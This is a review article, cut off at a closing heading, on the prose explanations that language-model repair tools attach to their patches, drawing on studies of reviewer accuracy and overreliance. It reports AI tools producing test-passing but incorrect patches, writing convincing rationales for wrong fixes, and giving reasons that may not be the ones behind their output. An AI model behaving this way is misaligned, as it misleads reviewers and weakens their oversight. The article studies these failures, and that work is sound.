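# Natural-language explanations attached to AI-generated bug and security fixes

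## What comes with a machine-generated fix and what the reviewer must decide

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. A repair tool takes a faulty program and some sign of the fault, such as a failing test, and produces a patch, a proposed change to the source code meant to remove the bug or vulnerability. For years, repair tools produced only the patch. As late as 2019, Liang, Hou and colleagues wrote in *How to Explain a Patch* that existing techniques left reviewers to work out a change without an explanation. Tools built on large language models usually provide one, since these models write prose as easily as code.

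An explanation is any natural-language text delivered with a patch. A rationale explains why the bug occurs and why the patch fixes it. A vulnerability description identifies the weakness behind a security fix, its cause, how it can be triggered and how serious it is. A change description, such as a commit message or pull request description, describes what the patch changes. The reviewer who decides whether to accept the patch often reads the explanation before the code. Researchers and toolmakers disagree about whether the text helps reviewers tell a correct fix from a wrong one or makes a wrong fix easier to accept.

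### From the report to the merge

A repair begins with a bug report or an alert from a scanner, a program that searches source code for known patterns of weakness. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reprints a bug report about Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing data. A developer working on a parser noticed that a method sometimes returned `null` (no object at all) and sometimes an empty array for the same empty string. The developer wanted the same value every time, but added, "Not sure which (`null` or `[]`) is expected though."

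A language-model tool given a bug report looks for the faulty code, and the model then produces a patch and some reasoning about the cause. That reasoning, or a tidied version of it, is the rationale. The person who ran the tool reads it first and may be its only reader if the tool runs in a code editor. When the tool starts from a scanner alert, it may add a vulnerability description. The code reviewer reads this description, as do the security staff who decide how urgent the fix is.

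Next the change becomes a commit, a recorded step in the project's history with a message attached. The tool or its user then opens a pull request, a request that the project accept the commit. Liang and colleagues describe a GitHub pull request as having a title, a description, a conversation between submitter and reviewers, and the code changes. The changes appear as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. The pull request description is written for the reviewer who decides whether to merge the change, while a maintainer may read the commit message years later to find out why a line exists.

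These texts are not all written at the same time. A rationale may come before the patch, while a model can write the change description afterwards from the diff alone. An error in one won't necessarily appear in the other.

### What passing the tests leaves open

Most tools run the project's tests before anyone sees the patch. A patch is plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it removes the fault in all cases without changing intended behaviour. Researchers call a plausible but incorrect patch overfitting, because it fits the tests but not the behaviour they were meant to represent.

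Older repair tools often produced patches that passed the tests but were wrong. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs packaged with their tests. The tools found test-passing patches for 47 bugs. The researchers reviewed 84 patches by hand and judged that only 9 bugs had a correct fix. Those tools predate language models, so the ratio is no guide to current ones, but the same kind of failure is still possible because a test suite checks only some inputs and a patch can be wrong on the rest.

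Some overfitting patches look reasonable at a glance. *ComPass* (2026) shows one for Lang-7, a Defects4J bug in a method that converts text to numbers. The method returned `null` for a string starting with two minus signs instead of raising an error. The repair tool replaced the faulty branch with a check that rejects a null string, but an earlier line already handles null strings, so the new check has no effect.

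Even after a patch passes a thorough test suite, a reviewer may still have to decide what the code should do, because a test can only enforce behaviour that somebody has already chosen. In the Jackson report nobody had chosen it, so a patch that returned `null` on every call would have met the literal request for consistency. The maintainers resolved this by adding a test that requires an empty array on both calls. *Can defects be fixed with weak test suites?* (2017) describes the same difficulty with Chart-4, a bug in which a program crashes on a null value. A fix could add a null check at the point of the crash or change the method that supplied the null so that it never returns one. The analysts chose the check partly because the surrounding code already tested the same variable for null, which suggested that null was a legitimate value there.

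### The parts of a patch explanation

Liang and colleagues read 300 merged bug-fixing pull requests from six open-source Java projects to find out what people write when they explain a patch. They sorted the content into five elements.

| Element | What it tells the reviewer | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | What the bug causes | 75.7% |
| Condition | When the bug occurs | 48.3% |
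| Change | How the patch repairs it | 37.0% |
| Position | Where in the code the bug occurs | 31.7% |
| Cause | Why the bug occurs | 22.3% |

Almost 70% of the pull requests contained two or three of the five elements, and only 2% contained all five. Developers left out whatever they expected a colleague to infer. For example, one title mentions adding a null check on a field name, so any Java programmer can infer that the check was missing. Where a patch changed several places, 73.8% of the explanations that gave a position gave only one.

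A reviewer can test the condition and consequence by running the program, and can check the position and change against the diff. The cause is harder to check because the reviewer must understand how the program is meant to work, and human developers omit it more often than any other element. The sample contains only merged requests that people wrote for colleagues who knew the project, so it shows what was enough in that setting but not whether the text improved anyone's judgment.

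Later researchers have used position, cause and change to grade machine-written explanations. In *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* (2026), Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues had GPT-5 repair 18 faulty quantum programs and explain each repair. With the fullest prompt, at least one of five attempts passed the tests for 17 of the 18 programs. Two of the researchers then graded the explanation from the first attempt on each program. They marked the position correct in 14 cases, the cause in 12 and the change in 7.

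The figure of 7 may be too low, because the graders measured correctness against the developers' own fix and could mark down an accurate description of a different patch that also worked. The change element did well in 16 of 18 cases on completeness, which measures whether the text covers everything the patch altered. Agreement between the two graders was also only moderate. Still, the grades show that an explanation can be right about where a bug is and wrong about other things, which a single verdict of "good" or "bad" would hide.

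### One bug and two repairs

The Jackson bug is JacksonCore-8 in Defects4J. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, use it as their opening example, from a benchmark of hand-labelled explanations. Jackson keeps a short text in one array, the current segment, and spreads a longer text over several. The faulty method, `getTextBuffer`, has to hand back the text as a single array. It works through five cases in order and stops at the first that applies:

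1. If the text still sits in a shared input buffer, return that buffer.
2. If an earlier call has left a finished array, return the array.
3. If an earlier call has left a finished string, convert it to an array and return that.
4. If there is only one segment, return the current segment. The fault is here, in the line `if (!_hasSegments) return _currentSegment;`.
5. Otherwise, join the segments into one array and return it.

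With a new, empty buffer, none of the first three conditions holds, so the method reaches the fourth case and returns the current segment. That array doesn't exist yet, so the caller receives `null`. If the caller then reads the contents as a string, the buffer stores an empty string as a side effect. On the next call the third condition holds, and the method converts the stored string into an array of length zero, which is why the bug report shows two different answers.

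Two research tools tried to repair the method. ThinkRepair, using the CodeLlama 13B model, produced an incorrect patch that passed every available test. Its explanation wrongly attributed the bug to returning the current segment when only one segment exists. When a buffer holds a short text, the current segment contains that text, so returning it is correct.

ReInFix, running on GPT-4o, produced a correct patch. In its explanation, the tool identified a possible null pointer exception, the error Java raises when a program uses `null` as if it were an object, and proposed checking the current segment for null before returning it.

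A reader could have caught the error in the first explanation by checking it against the bug report. If returning a single segment were wrong in itself, every short text would come back wrong, but the report describes a failure only for the empty string. ReInFix's explanation matches the symptom, because it accounts for the `null` without implying that ordinary short texts fail. The reader still needs the diff to see what the method returns after finding a null, since "add a null check" is compatible with a right answer and several wrong ones.

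Nguyen Tung and colleagues conclude from the pair that an incorrect explanation can help developers reject an unreliable repair. That seems right here, but the case is favourable because the two repairs are side by side and the correct answer is known. A reviewer at work usually has one patch, no known answer, and a test log, and ThinkRepair's test log was clean. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards, so the example shows how a rationale can go wrong, but not how often those from current models do.

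Reviewers also need to read the tests. The test generator in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* received the same bug report and wrote a test that requires both calls to return the same array object, while the maintainers' test requires only length zero. The paper calls the generated test too strict. In a later version of Jackson, the first call returns a shared empty array and the second builds a new one, which passes the maintainers' test but would fail the generated one.

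### Three ways a text can fail

An incorrect explanation is wrong about the bug, its cause or why the patch works, but it can still describe the diff accurately. In Lang-12, another Defects4J bug, a method that generates random strings never checks whether the array of permitted characters is null or empty. ThinkRepair instead changed a condition to hold when either of two numbers is zero, rather than only when both are, and its explanation described this change as the repair. Comparing the explanation with the diff would not have revealed that both were wrong, because they matched.

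A mismatch is a change description that claims something the patch does not do, or omits something it does. Even good code can have a mismatched description. *Automated Description Generation for Software Patches* (2024) shows a human-written patch to FFmpeg, a video-processing program, that corrects how the code assembles a string of timestamps. One machine-written description of the patch reads "fix memleak and plug leak", although the changed lines fix no memory leak.

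That description is also wrong about the bug, but a description can misstate the patch and still explain the bug correctly. This would happen if ReInFix's null check came with a commit message that gave the right cause but mentioned a new regression test that wasn't in the diff.

Unfaithful reasoning means that the stated reasons are not the ones that led the model to the patch, though they may be accurate on every point. Jackson's source code and its fix are public, so a model could reproduce the fix from its training data and then write a sound argument about null checks to go with it. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* raises the concern that a model may already have seen the benchmark's data. This does no harm to the review of that one patch, but it misleads a reviewer who takes the argument as a sign that the tool can reason its way through a later bug that has no published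 fix.

A wrong explanation can still be faithful. In Lang-12, the mistaken reason may well have been the model's real one. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues gave the model a rewritten but equivalent program, it gave the same explanation about the two numbers. This is weak evidence, because their prompt included the original patch and the model could have taken the explanation from it.

An explanation can also fail in more than one way. For Lang-40, a bug in case-insensitive search, ThinkRepair gave the cause as a stack overflow, a crash from runaway nested calls, but its patch added a second comparison in lower case. The explanation was wrong about the bug and unrelated to the patch. A reviewer can detect a mismatch by comparing the explanation with the patch, but needs knowledge of the program to detect an incorrect explanation and experiments on the model to detect unfaithful reasoning.

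### What studies measure

Experiments on explanations report several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Judgment accuracy is the share of patches that a reviewer accurately classifies as correct or incorrect. Agreement is the share of cases in which the reviewer follows the tool's recommendation, whether or not it is right. Overreliance is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong.

Suppose a tool recommends all of its patches and a share *p* of them is correct. A reviewer accepts a fraction *a* of the correct patches and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. Then

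- judgment accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)
- agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose a reviewer is given ten patches, six of them correct. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts four of the correct patches and one of the wrong ones, so accuracy is 70% and agreement is 50%. With explanations, the reviewer accepts all six correct patches and three of the four wrong ones. Agreement rises to 90%, but accuracy stays at 70% because the reviewer accepts two more correct patches and two more faulty ones. Explanations would look successful in a study that recorded only acceptance.

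Trust is a reviewer's attitude to the tool, usually measured by questionnaire, and confidence is how sure the reviewer feels about a particular judgment. Both can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls. The other common measure is time, but checking an explanation properly takes some minimum amount of it. The annotators who labelled explanations for Nguyen Tung and colleagues needed about 183 seconds for each, even with the developer's own fix in front of them. A reviewer who reviews a patch faster because of its explanation may have understood it sooner or may have stopped checking.

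The field is divided among three views of these explanations. The first is that they help reviewers, who can check the claimed cause against the code and catch a patch based on a wrong diagnosis. The second is that they persuade reviewers whether or not the patch is right, because a model can write equally fluent prose in both cases. The third is that executable evidence, such as tests, exploit replays, scanner reruns and recorded program values, should count for more than prose.

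## The view that explanations help: what developers ask for

A diff shows how the code changed but not what was wrong with it. A reviewer with only the diff has to find an input that triggers the bug, trace it to the faulty line and decide whether the change fixes the problem. Those who want repair tools to explain their patches argue that a good explanation shortens this work, because checking a stated cause is easier than discovering one. They also argue that explanations expose bad reasoning, as in the Jackson example, where ThinkRepair's explanation attributed the bug to behaviour the program depends on.

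Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, give a small example of a patch that needs explaining. A function copies `n` characters from one array to another and returns the number copied. If either array is shorter than `n`, the loop runs past the end of it (a buffer overflow). The function has three tests, and the correct return value in each is 3. A repair tool can pass all three by adding the condition `index<3` to the loop. The patched function still overflows on an array of two characters, and it now cuts a five-character copy short.

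A reviewer who sees this diff and three passing tests might take the 3 for a real limit. An explanation has to include a reason for the 3. If the stated reason is that no array holds more than three characters, the reviewer can look for such a rule and won't find one. For a correct patch, the reason would be that the index must stay below the length of both arrays. A vaguer phrase such as "adds a bounds check" would fit the good and bad patches equally well, as with the null check in the Jackson bug.

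### Debugging with unexplained patches

Three experiments gave programmers patches with no text attached. The repair tools are older than today's language-model tools, so the experiments are out of date on patch quality, but they still show how people work when they have a patch and no diagnosis.

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to fix five real Java bugs. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. For each bug, they got a bug report, tests and one hint, which was either the name of the faulty method or a machine-generated patch that passed the tests. Developers and students in an earlier study had ranked two such patches for each bug by how acceptable they looked. Tao and colleagues labeled the higher-ranked patch "high-quality"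 and the other "low-quality".

Participants got 48% of their fixes right with only the method name, 71% with the high-quality patch and 33% with the low-quality one. The drop from 48% to 33% was not statistically significant in the researchers' regression (p = 0.09), and the type of hint made no significant difference to debugging time. A later paper points out that the patches labelled high-quality correctly repaired only three of the five bugs.

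A good patch can show developers what caused a bug without a written explanation. The hardest bug was a missing condition five lines above the line that crashed. Among participants given the high-quality patch, 70% of the submitted fixes were correct, while nobody in the other two groups fixed the bug. One participant said the patch pointed precisely to the problem. But participants also complained about missing background. One who had received a low-quality patch wrote, "A context to the problem may have helped here," and others doubted that generated patches dealt with root causes.

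The later paper, *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019), reports a smaller study with a harder choice. Twelve developers from MIT's doctoral programme in computer science worked on two bugs in C programs, one in an image library and one in the PHP language's string functions. Half of the developers got the exact faulty line. The other half got five patches for each bug, all of which changed that line and passed the tests, though only one was correct. The developers with patches submitted roughly as many correct fixes as the others and took about as long to reach a first submission.

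Screen recordings help explain this result. On average, the developers with patches spent 21% of their time reading them and another 7.5% searching the code for variables the patches used. They spent the rest on the faulty code, the tests and the bug notes. One developer searched a PHP source file for every use of a variable called `ht`, which mattered only because a wrong patch had added it to the condition. The correct PHP patch disabled a whole branch of the code, and developers spent only about 3% of their time on patches of that kind. They might have spent longer on the correct patch if it had come with a sentence on why the branch was wrong, though the experiment didn't test this. Of the 12 fixes this group submitted, 7 were unchanged copies of the supplied patches, and most of those were wrong.

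Cambronero and colleagues concluded that patches alone may not be enough and that tools should also help developers understand the defect and how the patch relates to it. They mostly proposed providing recorded program data, such as execution traces, so the study is stronger evidence that developers need help diagnosing defects than that they need written explanations.

The most recent of the three experiments used newer repair tools. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) studied 40 graduate and senior undergraduate students with a median of six years' programming experience. Each participant had 30 minutes per bug to work on four of nine bugs from Defects4J. In one session they had only the tests. In the others they also saw a suggested patch, which was either the developers' own fix or a repair tool's patch that was correct or overfitting.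 Participants did not know which kind of patch they had, but they were warned that passing all the tests did not necessarily mean the bug was fixed.

| Patch shown to the participant | Submitted a correct fix | Submitted an overfitting fix | Submitted a fix that failed a test | Submitted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Overfitting, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
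| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The rows add up to 169 rather than 160 because the researchers counted nine sessions in both rows, as the tool's patch and the developers' patch were identical for the bug used in them. They report that a correct patch from a tool raised debugging success by 14,000%, a figure based on an odds ratio from a statistical model. Success rose from 15 in 40 sessions to 44 in 45. With an overfitting patch, it fell to 8 in 40, a drop that was only weakly significant (p = 0.08), and participants submitted an overfitting fix in 27 of those 40 sessions (67.5%).

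After each session, participants had to write down what had caused the bug, and their answers are the best support for this view. Participants failed to show that they understood the bug in 30.3% of cases where they had seen a correct patch and 75% of cases where they had seen an overfitting one. In 43 of the 57 cases where participants had seen a patch and couldn't explain the bug, they submitted the suggested patch anyway, at about the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

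Some participants were suspicious of the overfitting patches, and one wrote that a patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". On average, participants rated overfitting patches 6.05 out of 10 and correct tool-made patches 8.75, so they could tell that something was wrong with the overfitting ones. More experienced programmers were no better at spotting bad patches. A supporter of explanations could reasonably argue that a stated cause would have given participants something to test their doubts against. The three experiments didn't test this, because no participant received an explanation.

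### What developers say they want

In June 2021, Noller and colleagues surveyed software practitioners directly, asking 35 questions and keeping 103 responses, 78 of them from people who worked mainly as software developers. Most respondents (72%) were willing to review machine-generated patches. The same percentage would review no more than five before losing trust or interest, and 22% would review up to ten. Most (63%) wouldn't wait longer than an hour for a tool to produce anything.

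Those limits made the quality of each patch important. Noller and colleagues ran five repair tools of the period on 60 bugs, set a one-hour limit, and counted only the top ten patches. When the tool Fix2Fit had to find the faulty code by itself, it produced a plausible patch for 14 bugs and a correct one for 2. A reviewer who followed the stated limits would have spent most of their effort on wrong patches that passed the tests.

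When asked what other evidence or explanation should come with a patch, 10 of the 103 questionnaire respondents wanted a summary of the fix, covering the root cause, how the patch repaired it and how it could prevent future problems. This was the most common answer, but 78 respondents named nothing. When asked what else would increase their trust, 8 mentioned an explanation of the patch. By contrast, 93% agreed that additional test cases would increase their trust, and 85% agreed that the locations of the fault and the fix would help them validate a patch.

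These numbers don't allow a fair comparison between tests and explanations, because respondents could tick a box for test cases and for locations, while those who wanted a root cause had to type it in. Unprompted answers nearly always come out lower, so the low number for explanations doesn't show that developers care little about them. The survey shows that an explanation was the first thing that came to mind for those who wanted something extra, but it doesn't establish how many of the others would have ticked a box for one.

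In *How do developers really feel about bug fixing?*, Winter, Bowes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 386 developers about the work that a repair tool would replace. Of these developers, 33.2% called bug fixing always satisfying and 10.1% called it always frustrating, though researchers often describe it as drudgery. Among 357 written answers about what they liked least, 30.8% named the search for the bug or its cause. One developer wrote, "The process of finding; fixing is alright." If diagnosis is the part developers dislike, a tool that supplies a patch without a diagnosis leaves that part to the reviewer. Some developers would also lose a chance to learn, which 12.7% of the answers about what they liked most mentioned.

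The developers also rated possible features of a repair tool:

| Feature | Rated "extremely" important |
|---|---|
| Correctness of patches | 66.1% |
| Understandability or readability of patches | 54.2% |
| Human verification of patches | 51.6% |
| Test results for the patches | 34.5% |
| Speed of patch generation | 11.6% |

Developers here rated understandability well above test results, though a quick reading of Noller and colleagues suggests the opposite. But they were rating the readability of the patch itself, which a tool could improve by writing plainer code. The idea of adding text comes from Winter and colleagues' own recommendation that patches should be readable or come with information that helps people understand them. They thought the second option especially important for "alien" fixes, which look unlike anything a person would write.

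Winter and colleagues also relate their survey to earlier work on fault localisation, the task of finding which lines cause a failure. A previous survey, coincidentally also of 386 practitioners, found that respondents strongly wanted such tools to give reasons for marking code as suspicious. In an experiment with 34 developers, Parnin and Orso found that people quickly disregarded a debugging tool if they couldn't trust its results or understand how it had reached them. So developers' wish for reasons predates AI-written explanations.

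Meem, Smith and Johnson (2024), in *Exploring Experiences with Automated Program Repair in Practice*, surveyed 331 practitioners about the help they used when fixing bugs. Respondents turned to co-workers and ChatGPT more often than to repair tools. This is consistent with the view that explanations help, because a colleague or chatbot can answer questions about why the code fails, which the repair tools of the time mostly could not. But respondents may also have turned to colleagues and chatbots because they were easier to get hold of.

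A recruitment notice that appears to be for this survey, It Will Never Work in Theory's *Help Us Learn More About Automated Program Repair* (2023), dates from April 2023, so the answers in all three surveys come from a period when few developers had worked with a tool that diagnosed a bug, patched it and wrote up the result. Winter and colleagues described program repair in two general sentences because they wanted gut feelings. Developers who now read machine-written rationales every day may want them more, or may be tired of them.

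### Short, specific and tied to what the code should do

The respondents who asked Noller and colleagues for a summary wanted a brief one, and other answers in the same survey suggest why. Most respondents (71 of 103) preferred little interaction with a repair tool after giving it the initial input, and 82% said they usually fixed a bug within two hours, so they might choose to fix a bug themselves rather than read a long explanation of it.

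They also wanted a cause, and Eladawy and colleagues' marking scheme offers a good standard for one. When the researchers judged whether participants had understood a bug, they gave no credit for answers such as "It was due to a null pointer exception", which names only the symptom. The same test works for a machine-written rationale. A rationale that gives the error type and method name may read like a diagnosis but add nothing to the bug report.

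Some developers also want a tool to understand what the program is meant to do. Winter and colleagues analysed 217 comments from developers who wanted to choose among several fixes, and 13.4% of these raised the concern that a tool lacks contextual understanding. One developer objected that the tool does not know "what the intended functionality of the program is". A rationale can meet this objection by stating the requirement the patch is supposed to satisfy and its source, such as a documented rule, a test or the bug report. The reviewer can then dispute the requirement separately from the code. In the array example, a maintainer can accept or reject the requirement that "the copy must stop at the end of the shorter array" without reading the loop.

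Concrete values help for a similar reason. In a study by Cambronero and colleagues, developers searched PHP source files to find out what certain variables did. A line such as "`n` is 4 here, but the destination holds 3 characters" would answer that kind of question at once, and a reader could check it by running the program. Most participants in a later experiment with AutoSD, a repair tool that shows its debugging steps, also said they wanted explanations.

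### From attribution scores to sentences

In the 2025 surveys, people said which explanation format they found easiest to follow. These formats describe which parts of the input led a model to its output, rather than giving a rationale.

The best-known method of this kind is SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the pieces of the input, called tokens. A token's score is its average contribution over every order in which the tokens could be added. Suppose a repair model reads two tokens, A and B, and adds a null check. The probability of the null check is 0.1 with neither token visible, 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both. A raises the probability by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5. By the same calculation, B scores 0.2. The two scores add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

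SHAP scores the influence of every input token on each token a repair model writes. A 100-token method and a 20-token patch would produce 2,000 scores, which few reviewers would want to read. Lamahewage, Cooray and colleagues (2025), in *Scholia*, built two versions that are easier to read: a text explanation of the scores and a picture, called patch transformation, of how the patch takes shape according to the influence of different tokens. In their survey of 106 people, 68.9% agreed that the text was easy to understand, compared with 64.2% for the picture and 17.9% for the original SHAP output.

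People clearly preferred sentences to a mass of scores, though the picture did nearly as well as the text. But the text and the picture both describe the model. In the Jackson bug, a high score for `_hasSegments` would show that the model relied on that name when it wrote the patch, but the reviewer would still have to check whether the condition was wrong. Text based on these scores is more relevant to unfaithful reasoning, since the scores come from measuring the model's behaviour, not from its own account of its reasons.

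Even for that purpose, the scores need to be reliable. *How Faithful Are Post hoc Explanations for Transformer Based Software Models* (2026) reports that existing methods often give unstable or inconsistent scores on code, and proposes a new method. Rewriting unstable scores as sentences makes them easier to read but no more reliable, and hides the messiness that might have made a reader doubt them.

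*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in …* (2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which also aims for readability but does so by scoring larger features of the input. Its developers found that it gave less weight to irrelevant features than baseline methods did. They also surveyed 37 practitioners and concluded that FeatureSHAP helped them interpret a model's output and make better-informed decisions. The survey bears more directly on whether explanations improve reviews, but surveys are a weak way to measure the quality of decisions, and the work covers software engineering models in general.

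### Wanting an explanation and deciding well

Developers do seem to want explanations, although the surveys don't establish how many want them or how strongly. Nor does wanting explanations show that developers would make better decisions with them. Winter and colleagues themselves warn that stated attitudes do not necessarily match behaviour, and the experiments with unexplained patches contain two examples of this mismatch.

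In Winter and colleagues' survey, 88.0% of developers ranked a tool that offers several fixes first, ahead of one that offers a single fix for approval or applies fixes by itself. One respondent thought that having a choice would stop people from rubber-stamping fixes. But a choice didn't help in an earlier study by Cambronero and colleagues, where developers mostly picked a wrong patch. This is weak evidence, since the study had only 12 participants and two bugs, and a defender of explanations could argue that the choice failed because nothing explained the differences between the patches.

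The other concerns satisfaction. Eladawy and colleagues' participants rated their likelihood of using a patch-suggesting tool in future 9.0 out of 10, and 90% said the suggestions had helped them fix or at least locate the bugs. The same people had submitted an overfitting fix in two-thirds of the sessions with an overfitting patch. Their high ratings were reasonable, because most of the suggestions they saw were correct and very useful. But they gave those ratings without knowing which of their fixes were wrong, and reviewers who praise the explanations on real patches usually don't know which fixes are wrong either.

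There is evidence from a neighbouring field, spreadsheet fault prediction, that text improves understanding. In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2023) gave 120 people a spreadsheet in which a machine-learning tool had highlighted three faulty formulas. One group saw only a score for how suspicious each formula was, such as 80.92%. The other groups also saw an explanation in one of several styles. All participants then described in their own words what might be wrong with each formula, and human judges assessed the answers. Well-designed natural-language explanations improved understanding and raised trust in the tool.

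This is better evidence than a survey of preferences, because participants had to show what they had understood. It supports the claim that a good explanation saves some of the work of diagnosis, at least for spreadsheet users, who often have no training in software engineering. It does not test the claim that explanations expose bad reasoning, because every formula the tool highlighted was faulty. A participant could have believed the tool every time without reading the explanations and been right.

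## The view that explanations persuade: why a wrong fix can read well

The spreadsheet experiment did not test the case that most worries critics of explanations, when the tool is wrong. A language model can write a reason for any patch, and because it has learned from many sound bug diagnoses, it can write in the same style about a patch that fixes nothing. ThinkRepair's explanation of the Jackson bug included a real line of code and a specific condition, as a good diagnosis would, but attributed the bug to behaviour the program depends on.

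Reviewers learned to judge explanations by reading ones their colleagues wrote. A person who hasn't understood a bug usually finds it hard to explain clearly, so a clear explanation is some evidence of understanding. Critics argue that it is almost no evidence when a model writes it, but that reviewers still treat it as evidence. In their view, the explanation therefore makes reviewers more willing to accept both good and bad patches.

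### How much a convincing text should count

Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. It gives the chance that a patch is correct once the reviewer has found its explanation convincing:

P(correct | convincing) = P(convincing | correct) × P(correct) / P(convincing)

The denominator counts every convincing text, whether its patch is correct or wrong. Suppose 60 of every 100 patches are correct, and the reviewer finds the text convincing for 95% of those, or 57 patches. The table compares two tools that differ only in how often their wrong patches come with convincing text.

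| Per 100 patches | Tool A: 85% of wrong patches read well | Tool B: 30% of wrong patches read well |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches with convincing text | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong patches with convincing text | 34 | 12 |
| Chance of correctness if the text convinces | 63% | 83% |
| Chance of correctness if it doesn't | 33% | 10% |

A convincing text from tool A raises the chance that the patch is correct from 60% to only about 63%, while the same text from tool B raises it to about 83%. The new odds are the starting odds of 3 to 2 multiplied by the ratio of the two rates, which is 95/85, or about 1.1, for tool A and 95/30, or about 3.2, for tool B.

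A reviewer who accepts every patch with a convincing explanation and rejects the rest judges 63% of tool A's patches correctly and 85% of tool B's. An unconvincing explanation is a useful warning with either tool, but only 9% of tool A's patches have one.

An explanation that carries little information mainly harms readers who don't realize this. For example, a reviewer who reads tool A's explanation as if it came from tool B will believe that a patch is 83% likely to be right when the true figure is 63%. The argument therefore depends on two empirical claims: that models write about equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers, and that readers give those explanations more weight than they deserve.

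Both may depend on the reader. A Jackson maintainer would know that a short text normally sits in one segment and would probably reject ThinkRepair's explanation at once, but a newcomer to the project might not.

### Explanations and overreliance in other tasks

Much of the research on these claims comes from outside software, from tasks in which an AI recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Early studies seemed to show that explanations improve these decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they compared, the AI would have done better alone. In one of them, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were 51.1% accurate on their own and 74.6% accurate with help from a model that was 87.0% accurate by itself.

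In that setting, any text that makes people agree more often will raise accuracy. If an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by ten percentage points, accuracy rises by six points when the AI is right 80% of the time and falls by two points when it is right 40% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Across the studies, 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument, and the researchers prepared one for every answer option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone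 and at a similar length.

Adding explanations to the confidence score didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, participants scored 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw the AI's highlighted evidence for its answer. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

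For book reviews, however, the explanations improved participants' performance on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw some obvious errors early on and learned to rely on the AI less. The LSAT result is the most relevant of the three to patch review, because those participants read prose arguments that were equally polished for right and wrong answers.

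In a later experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, which the researchers obtained by asking ChatGPT why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. A repair tool does much the same when it describes a patch it has already produced.

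| Participants' response | Right answer, no explanation | Right answer, explained | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Rated the justification (out of 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

The ratings almost directly measure the first empirical claim. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51. The last row may matter as much for code review, because a reviewer who has no further questions is unlikely to discover that the diagnosis is wrong.

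However, Kim and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so participants had little knowledge to check the text against. The explanations still raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, because they increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. Agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise because it was already high without explanations.

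Some participants did notice faults in the text. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have this warning sign less often.

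Links to sources worked better than explanations. When there was no explanation, links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When wrong answers had both links and an explanation, agreement went back up to 76.9%.

Kim and colleagues' findings on explanations and contradictions agree with those of a smaller fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Participants who had help were also overconfident. Even when they were wrong, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations produced less of this overconfidence than retrieved passages did.

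A language model's wrong explanations need not resemble its right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that the model's answer was right. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

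But the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers could. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of the explanations to those probabilities, so that an answer with a low probability came with an expression of doubt, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates became more accurate. A repair tool that did this would move from tool A in the table towards tool B, provided that its internal probabilities helped predict whether its patches were correct.

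### Training that rewards convincing text

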